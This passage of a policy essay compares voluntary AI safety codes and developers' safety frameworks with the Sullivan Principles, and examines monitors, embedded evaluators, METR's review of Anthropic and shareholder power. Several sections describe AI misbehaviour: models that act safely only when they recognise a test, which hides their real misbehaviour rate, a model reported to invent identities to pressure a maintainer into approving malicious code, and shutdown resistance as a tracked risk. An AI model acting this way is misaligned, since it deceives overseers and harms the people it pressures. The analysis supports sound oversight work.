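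Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still have scored only 52 percent. A signatory could therefore keep its Seoul promise to publish a framework even if that framework scored only 8 percent.

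### How developers rewrote their frameworks

The Seoul commitments leave the details to each company's safety framework, and the company can rewrite it.

Anthropic published the first of these documents in September 2023. It defined a series of safety levels, modelled on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stronger protections as models became more capable. If a model's capabilities got ahead of the protections, Anthropic would pause training until the protections caught up. OpenAI published a trial version of its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

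OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe, from the four risks tracked in the first version. Under that version, a high enough risk in any of the four could block a release. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and other means. The revision also allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones.

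Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tests for in September 2025, as well as the risk that a model might resist attempts to shut it down. Within six months, one leading developer had dropped roughly the same risk that another had added. An investor who wanted to hold only companies that "follow their framework" would be judging them by different standards.

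Anthropic made the largest retreat in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy withdrew the promise to pause unilaterally whenever its protections fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved some of the strongest measures into the second group. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

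In the same revision, Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases, which should make it easier to see what the company is doing. In the compliance condition, the new version may have raised *q*, the chance that outsiders learn of a breach, while removing the promise that would have been most expensive to keep.

Kaplan may be right about the effect on safety, since the public could be worse off if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its customers. But the argument for the original promise was that it would hold when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic dropped it after competition had made it harder to keep. A promise that a developer can drop at that point is not binding.

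No single company that signed the Sullivan Principles could lower the standard for itself. A company that found the code too expensive had to leave, and the programme's lists made its departure visible. An AI developer that weakens its safety framework, by contrast, stays on the list of Seoul signatories. Outsiders can find out what has changed only by comparing the long old and new versions.

### One promise kept and one missed

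Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a fairly good example of a developer keeping a burdensome promise. Anthropic's framework required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the new model could do this, but it could not rule it out, so it applied the stronger protections.

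The protections included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block dangerous answers. Running them costs money because they need extra computing. A research version that Anthropic had described a few months earlier added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to answer users. The research version also refused slightly more harmless requests, which annoys customers. The version that Anthropic used with Opus 4 may have been cheaper to run.

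This is better evidence than a high score on the White House commitments, because Anthropic had stated the trigger in advance and it led to a visible, costly measure. It is still not conclusive. Anthropic might have installed the classifiers without a framework, to avoid the scandal of a terrorist using its model. The company kept its promise about misuse, but eight days earlier, just before it had to meet the standard's security requirements, it had narrowed them so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

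Google agreed under the White House commitments to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety evaluations. It did not keep this promise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without such a report. Google published a short document about three weeks later, but critics complained that it contained little about safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

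Google first said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In response to the letter, it said it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It also said that outside testers, among them the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

The first reply depends on what counts as a release. The public could already use the model, so most people would probably say Google had released it, but the commitments did not mention experimental versions. Arthur D. Little had the authority to decide when Loctite disputed its grade, but no one had that authority here. The dispute over Gemini ended with the parliamentarians and Google each repeating their position.

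Google's delay did little obvious harm, since it published a report within weeks. But the delay matters because this was one of the easiest promises in the code to keep. Google had apparently already done the tests and only had to write up the results before the launch.

### How the AI codes compare with the Sullivan system

By 1985 the Sullivan system had four parts that worked together, and none of the AI codes has all four.

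| Code | Named signatories | Common reporting form | Published grades | Someone who acts on the grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sullivan Principles, 1985 | Yes, 178 American companies | Yes, every year | Yes, every year | Universities, pension funds, some states |
| White House, 2023 | Yes, 16 companies | No | Only from outside researchers | Nobody named in the code |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | No, but organisations file reports by name | Yes, through the OECD | No | Nobody named in the code |
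| Seoul, 2024 | Yes, 20 companies | No, each writes its own framework | Only from outside researchers | Nobody named in the code |
| Dumfries House, 2026 | No | No | No | Nobody named in the announcement |

None of the three codes has both signatories and a reporting form. Companies signed the White House and Seoul codes, but only the Hiroshima code has a form, and it has no signatories. If all the Seoul signatories had to complete the OECD's Hiroshima form, a researcher could compare their answers line by line instead of searching hundreds of web pages, as Wang and colleagues had to. Arthur D. Little's questionnaire made that kind of search unnecessary for the Sullivan Principles.

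A compulsory form would also let the public tell a company that refused to answer from one that answered badly. The public could do this under the Sullivan Principles because a signatory that failed to report lost its place on the list. Under the White House commitments, both companies would score zero. If a company expects a bad answer to do more damage than no answer, it therefore has a reason to say nothing about, for example, how many of its staff can copy its model weights.

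Some secrecy is reasonable for AI developers, more so than it was for companies in South Africa. A signatory risked little by revealing its lowest wage, but a developer that described its security in detail could help someone break in. A code could let an outside monitor see the details in private and publish only a grade. The monitor would need access and expertise, and people who compile public scorecards don't have that access or any right to demand it.

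An organization outside a voluntary code can grade AI developers, as the Future of Life Institute does in its safety index. But a developer that gets a D can reject the index's standard as well as dispute the facts. When Arthur D. Little gave a Sullivan signatory a failing grade, the company could dispute the facts but could hardly reject the standard, because it had signed the promises that the questionnaire covered and had agreed to answer the questions.

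The most important missing part is a response to the grades. In the Sullivan system, large investors asked for individual grades before anyone published them. Researchers have scored AI companies without any institution having promised to use the scores, so when Apple received 13 percent, no rule like Connecticut's required anyone to stop buying its shares.

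## Who could check an AI safety code, and what would they need to see?

Connecticut could write Sullivan grades into its investment law because Arthur D. Little already published them. A pension fund that wanted a similar rule for AI developers would need a monitor that could find out which models a company has, which tests it ran on them, what the results were, and whether the promised safeguards were working before anyone used the models.

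Even a full list of a developer's models is hard to get, because developers use new models internally before releasing them and never release some at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the company had made one sudden jump and otherwise kept its usual pace. The scores of its unreleased models made that argument hard to defend.

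| What the monitor must establish | Published documents | Access to the model | Internal records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which models exist | Only those the company has announced | Only those the company hands over | Training runs, and the date staff began using each model |
| Which tests the company ran | Only those it chose to describe | Nothing, though the monitor can run its own tests | Complete test logs, including abandoned tests |
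| What the tests found | The company's summary | Whether the monitor gets the same results | Raw results, and what staff made of them |
| Whether safeguards came first | The company's word | Whether the safeguards work today | The dates when staff turned on the safeguards and opened access |

An outsider can judge from published documents whether a company has a safety framework and how clear it is, as Stelling and colleagues did. But those documents can't reveal a failure that the company itself has missed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An outsider who tested the model during those months might have found the gap, but only internal records could show when it began.

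In the compliance condition, *q* is the chance that a monitor finds a breach and publishes it. If a company uses a model only internally, the monitor must also learn that the model exists. Suppose a monitor with internal records has a 90 percent chance of learning about the model, a 50 percent chance of then finding that the company skipped a test, and a 90 percent chance of publishing. Multiplying these gives a *q* of about 0.41. Without the records, the chance of learning about the model might be only 30 percent, which would lower *q* to about 0.14. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example kept its promise only when *q* was above 0.25, so at the same costs it would skip the tests if the monitor lacked the records.

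### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. This was part of a plan he proposed to slow AI development. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI said it would do the same.

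Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find dangerous behaviour, assessing alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

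METR's team followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and notes that Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six now have company equipment and workspace. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

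In an earlier exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An evaluator who still had access to the company's offices and systems after the three weeks could repeat the attacks to check the fixes.

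### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside look at a frontier developer's internal data, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Anthropic gave them data on training, computing power and staffing, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves, so the study was almost entirely a check of internal records.

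Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it.

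Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details were confidential and could help rival developers speed up. The assessment had begun two months before the October arrangement, which had narrower categories. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

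Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, since a monitor that published instructions for faster AI research could make a race between developers worse. But Anthropic also benefits from secrecy, and it decided what to remove. Readers can't tell whether a removed detail was dangerous or just embarrassing. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot assessment of four developers, states that, apart from noted exceptions, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. The November subject, how to build better models faster, was probably much more commercially sensitive.

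Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. If a code required companies to devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety research, anyone checking compliance would need this information.

### What Anthropic wrote in public and in private

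METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report shows what internal records can add. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

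The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet the threshold, the company must either observe or expect this pace, and AI must be a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

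Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, took the November findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the twofold threshold. That same week, Anthropic had told prospective investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models. Anthropic was already close to saying so, so the timing doesn't prove that METR changed its mind. But anyone who had only the public August report would have believed the company was further from the threshold than its private figures suggested.

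In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, which is some evidence that a monitor can publish a critical review and still be given access again.

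### Who pays the monitor, and who can dismiss it?

Arthur D. Little was paid by the companies it graded and relied mostly on their own reports. METR is better placed on both counts. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. It could also check employees' beliefs against recorded data. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but a monitor with only a questionnaire would have had only the staff estimate.

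Accenture's position is closer to Arthur D. Little's. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

| | Arthur D. Little, 1985 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Accenture at Anthropic, 2026 |
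| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | All signatories, through fees | Donors, with free model use from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who picks the measures | Arthur D. Little, with advice from the companies | METR, but Anthropic can decline requests for data | No standard yet |
| Who may publish | Arthur D. Little | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | No standard yet |
| Who can dismiss the monitor | No single signatory | Anthropic, by ending access | Probably Anthropic, as the client |

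METR's weakest point is that Anthropic can dismiss it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Some METR employees have close social ties to AI company staff, some of whom share a research centre with METR. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR disclosed that one member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

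METR's record of critical reviews answers part of this, since a captured monitor would be unlikely to have published them, but the point about authority remains. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. If the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments paid into a common fund that hired the monitor, no single company could dismiss it, just as no single Sullivan signatory could dismiss Arthur D. Little.

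More access also makes the monitor a more attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had tried in May to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A monitor that held internal records from several developers would be a better target than any one of them unless it protected those records as well as the developers do.

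### Government testers and proposals for auditing

A public institute doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines, and they can't dismiss it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models. Anthropic reported that in one of these tests, its Claude Mythos 5 model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. But a government tester that gets a model by agreement, like any other outsider with access only to the model, can find out how it behaves and may still not know which other models the company is using or what the company's own staff found.

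The public and private monitors also overlap. METR lists the British institute, a consortium run by America's standards agency, and the European AI Office among its partners, and it gives the AI Office technical help. This spreads scarce expertise, but several monitors could share any flaw in METR's methods.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Under such a law, the company could no longer dismiss the monitor. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress could already subpoena the full METR report, including the redacted parts. Legislators could then see the evidence without revealing it to rival developers, as long as they kept it confidential, but the subpoena would cover only that report.

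Cotra thinks people are talking about auditing AI safety before the science can support it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed rules, but AI safety has no such rules. She therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop.

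Her objection is strong against a claim such as "the risk from this model is low", but much weaker against "we ran these tests on this model before our staff began using it", which a monitor with the right records could verify now. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has likewise said that access needs to come with expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat.

### How a company could game a grade

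The Sullivan grades rewarded donations, so companies bought classrooms and ambulances. An AI grade would similarly lead developers to do more of whatever it counted.

If a monitor gave one point for each safety test, a company could split one test of 200 questions into ten tests of 20, using the same questions, and earn ten points instead of one. It could also add tests that every model passes. Someone would have to notice that the added tests were useless, because a simple count wouldn't show it.

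Scoring reports by page count would be worse. Anthropic's 186-page August risk report disclosed the classifier gap, which made the company look bad, but an equally long version that replaced this disclosure with more description of the company's procedures would have earned the same score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing so much, but only on the assumption that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Counting incidents would create a different problem, because a company that searched hard for its own failures would report more of them than one that didn't look.

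A monitor can reduce gaming by choosing what to check itself, after the company has submitted its results. Suppose a company reports 40 tests but invented the results of five. If the monitor picks eight of the 40 at random and repeats them, it has about a 69 percent chance of including at least one invented result. If the company knows in advance which eight the monitor will repeat, it can report those eight honestly, and the chance falls to zero.

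### When models recognize tests

Companies in South Africa could make their operations look better before a visit from Arthur D. Little, but an AI model can itself change its behavior when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is increasingly common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass without being safe. METR raised this concern when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur.

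The effect on a test can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations, never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and recognizes 90 percent of tests. The monitor will then observe misbehaviour in 10 percent of the remaining tenth, or 1 percent of all tests. In general:

observed rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognized)

A model that misbehaves in 2 percent of real situations and recognizes half of its tests would also misbehave in 1 percent of tests. The monitor can't tell these two models apart unless it knows how often each recognizes a test. It can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Counting these remarks therefore probably underestimates how often the model recognizes tests, and any estimate of the real misbehavior rate based on that count is probably too low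 as well.

Cotra notes that when a model does well on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company's training made it safer or only taught it to do well on those benchmarks. A monitor that kept some of its tests secret would make the second explanation less likely, but the model might still recognize an unfamiliar test as a test.

The best remedy is to examine what the model did during real work. Models write code and run experiments every day inside a frontier developer, and the logs of that work are internal records. An embedded evaluator could check a random sample of them for cases where a model broke its instructions. The model would have had fewer cues that it was being tested, though the logs still wouldn't reveal how it would behave in a rare, high-stakes situation that had never come up.

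### One clause, written two ways

A vague clause on testing might read:

> Signatories will carry out appropriate safety testing before deploying advanced models.

No evidence could settle whether a company had broken this clause, so a monitor could only offer an opinion, which the company could dispute. A single test log might be enough to show compliance, because the clause doesn't define "appropriate". The company could also argue that a model its own employees use every day is not "deployed", much as Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was only experimental.

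A checkable version would be longer:

> Before anyone outside the testing team uses a new model, even within the company, the signatory will run every test on the monitor's current list that measures help with biological weapons. It will test the version it intends to use and give the monitor the complete logs within seven days. If any score is above the listed limit, nobody outside the testing team may use the model until the monitor has confirmed that the listed safeguards work.

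Five kinds of evidence would settle whether a company kept this clause. Access records give the date when other staff first used the model. Test logs give the date of each test, and a digital fingerprint of the model file identifies the version. The monitor can repeat a random sample of the tests to check the scores, and its own dated confirmation of the safeguards shows whether they came first. If the access records begin on 3 March and the first test ran on 10 March, the company broke the clause, regardless of its intentions.

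The company could still hide a model by leaving it out of the records. A monitor could look for this by comparing the list of training runs with the company's use of computing power. If the listed runs and other known work account for only 70 percent of that use, the monitor should ask what the remaining 30 percent was for. This comparison requires the same kind of data as the check that Anthropic dropped.

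A numerical threshold is checkable only if someone can measure the number well enough. Anthropic set a twofold threshold, but METR's benchmark estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. The threshold also covers what the company expects, so part of the evidence is the company's own forecast. A code could fix the method in advance by naming the benchmarks, the starting period and the formula. The company and the monitor would then get the same answer, even if both thought the formula was imperfect.

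A company could follow the longer clause exactly and still release a model with a danger that the clause doesn't list. Sullivan dealt with the same problem by adding requirements every few years. An AI monitor would probably have to revise its list every few months, and signatories would have to agree to tests they had not yet seen.

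## Do investors have power over the leading AI developers?

Even a monitor with full access can only report that a developer has broken a promise. Someone else has to penalize the developer, and investors would struggle to do that at most of the leading companies. Founders control the votes at Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Google and Meta also earn so much from advertising that one pension fund's refusal to invest would barely affect them.

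### Who holds the votes

| Developer | Who controls the votes | Main sources of money | Can the public buy shares? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Seven founders on most matters, and a trust that elects most directors | Customers, share sales, cloud and chip companies | Since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation that appoints the board | Customers and private investors, including Microsoft | Not yet |
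| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half | Advertising and cloud computing | Yes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61 percent | Advertising | Yes |
| Microsoft | No controlling owner | Software and cloud computing | Yes |
| Amazon | No controlling owner | Retail and cloud computing | Yes |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | Satellites, rockets and share sales | Since June 2026 |

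The founders of Google and Meta hold special shares with ten votes each, so they can own a small part of their company and still win every vote. Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote. They are the only companies in the table where outside shareholders could defeat management, though a campaign would need the support of large index fund managers such as BlackRock.

When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its foundation kept about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft held about 27 percent. SOC Investment Group, an American group that works with union pension funds, lists OpenAI in *Artificial Intelligence* among the developers planning to sell shares to the public.

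Ownership varies more among the main Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The fund paid for DeepSeek's early models, so the company had no outside shareholders to satisfy. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, but a partnership of its senior managers can nominate a majority of the directors. Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

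### Anthropic's five classes of shares

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells them shares. Trading began on 19 November after an offering of about $81 billion, the largest on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's structure as "novel" and divides its shares into five classes.

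| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and earlier investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
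| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

If every public shareholder voted one way and the founders voted the other, the founders would win by 50.1 to 49.9 percent. The founders decide by majority how to cast their single share, so any four of the seven can control the result (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Based on the share counts in the filing, four founders together own roughly 6 percent of the company, and they have pledged to give most of that away.

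Anthropic's prospectus says public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The one narrow exception is when no majority of the founders agrees. Their votes are then divided in the same proportion as the public's, so the public would in effect decide if the founders split three to three with one abstention.

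The founders' share expires once the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days, but the trust's share never expires. The trustees, who include former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and national security expert Richard Fontaine, have no financial stake in Anthropic. One of the five trustee seats was empty when Anthropic filed.

Formally, Anthropic's trust is the strongest check on the founders, because the directors it elects can outvote the others and could replace the chief executive. But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

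It is very hard for outside shareholders to enforce the trust agreement. To sue, they must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes continuously for a year and stay above that level throughout the lawsuit, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest single investor in the world, held 0.05 percent of SpaceX in August, according to *Norges oliefond ejer SpaceX-aktier for 8 mia. kr* (Lindahl-Jessen, 2026). It would take about 200 holdings of that relative size to reach 10 percent.

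Another kind of lawsuit is easier to bring but probably harder to win. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated public purpose. Delaware law lets holders of $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue if the directors fail to do this. But courts give directors wide discretion in striking this balance, so a shareholder who merely thought Anthropic should have tested a model for longer would probably lose.

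### Does founder control protect safety?

Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) likewise presents the voting structure, modelled on that of the software company Palantir, as a safeguard for Anthropic's safety mission. The argument is reasonable as far as voting goes. A hedge fund that bought 20 percent of the ordinary shares and demanded shorter safety tests would lose the vote, but so would a pension fund that demanded longer ones.

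Profit-seeking investors can still put pressure on a company without votes. If they expect a delay to cost $20 billion in profit, they can mark down a company worth $1.75 trillion by about 1.1 percent. A founder with 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, would lose roughly $230 million on paper, and employees would lose money too. Safety-minded investors can't easily lower the price as much by selling, because other investors buy the shares. Founder control therefore blocks both groups at the annual meeting, but profit-seeking investors, the more powerful group, keep their influence over the share price.

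Anthropic's contracts add to the pressure to keep releasing models. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If these payments fell evenly over eight years, Anthropic would owe about $25 billion for computing during a 90-day delay, whether or not the new model was earning anything. Sharma suggests that before a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day pause. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, so it could probably survive one, but a longer pause would be much harder to pay for.

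Founder control also does not protect a commitment from the founders. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, nine months before it had any public shareholders. Jared Kaplan, who defended the change, is one of the seven people who now share the controlling vote. Under the current policy, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. A risk report needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' systems already pose much of the risk. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

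In the compliance condition, founder control mainly protects the founders' own concern for safety, which is part of *b*. It lowers *L*, the loss from a breach, because shareholders can't vote out the people responsible.

### How shareholders voted on AI

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that an investor puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) reports that these proposals are not legally binding, but that companies can feel pressure to take them seriously.

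Some AI proposals won substantial support in 2024 but not a majority. At Apple, 37.5 percent of votes favoured a report on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. At Microsoft's December meeting, about 36 percent supported a report on where the company got its training data. At Amazon, only about 10 percent supported a board committee on AI.

Proposals at Meta and Alphabet asked for reports on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation. They won 16.7 and 17.6 percent of votes respectively, but these totals include the founders, who could defeat any proposal by themselves. If a fraction *s* of all votes cast supports a proposal, and founders with a fraction *f* of the company's votes oppose it, then:

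support among outside holders ≥ *s* / (1 − *f*)

For Meta, this gives outside support of at least 43 percent (0.167 / 0.39). The true figure is higher because some outside holders don't vote. If holders of a quarter of the outside votes didn't vote, support among the rest would be about 52 percent, so the proposal could have won most of the outside votes cast and still lost by five to one. At Alphabet, where the founders have about 51 percent of the votes, outside support was at least 36 percent.

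In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, which gave investors a new reason to press Alphabet. In a proposal for the June 2026 shareholder meeting, more than 40 investors with $1.15 trillion in combined assets asked how the company oversees governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported the proposal against management's wishes (Nolan 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). The coalition directly held $2.2 billion in Alphabet shares, about 0.05 percent of the company. Its members did not expect to win, but they hoped the pressure would lead to a meaningful review.

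The Danish pension company PFA and two other investors put a broader request to the same meeting. They wanted Alphabet's board to take clear, formal responsibility for the risks AI poses to individuals, society and investors, according to Børsen's *PFA har milliarder investeret i Alphabet* (2026). A monitor could check whether a board had done this by reading its committee rules, but the rules would not show whether engineers ran a particular test.

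In its latest proposals, announced on 30 November 2026, SOC asks Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to disclose how much revenue their AI products bring in and how much they need to earn a competitive return on their investment. These disclosures could help outsiders estimate what a safety delay would cost. They could also make delays less likely, since a company that publishes a revenue target has a new reason to release a model in time to meet it.

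Anthropic's IPO prospectus is full of warnings about AI, but it treats harm mainly as a risk to the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that the prospectus covers how AI could hurt Anthropic's shareholders and leaves out how the company's products could hurt everyone else. An investor who relied on it would have good reason to worry about lawsuits, but much less reason to object to harms that Anthropic couldn't be made to pay for.

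### The plan to abolish the federal rule

Shareholders may soon find it harder to make these proposals. Rule 14a-8 requires American companies to print qualifying proposals in the voting papers they send to shareholders. An investor who has held $2,000 of shares for three years can submit a proposal under the rule. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, proposed to abolish the rule and leave the matter to state law and companies' own documents. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the commission's legal authority.

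The SEC would also let managers vote more of other people's shares. Most investors don't attend meetings and instead return a card that authorizes management to vote on their behalf. Under the new rule, if somebody raised a safety proposal that wasn't printed on the card, management could vote those investors' shares against it, except where the holder had ticked a box to prevent this. If holders of 100 million shares returned their cards and holders of 10 million of those shares ticked the box, management could cast 90 million votes against the proposal.

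The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, which is tiny next to the value of the companies concerned. McRitchie (2026), who campaigns for shareholder rights and wants Congress to stop the change, objects in *Lobby Day* that the SEC put no value on the rule's benefits, such as early warning of risks. The comment period ended on 20 November, and the commission could take a final vote before the 2027 round of meetings. McRitchie wants the current rule to keep applying to proposals that investors have already submitted, including SOC's.

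Companies had already gained more freedom to exclude shareholder proposals. They used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could lawfully exclude one, but in November 2025 the staff stopped answering most of these requests, which pushes disputes towards the courts.

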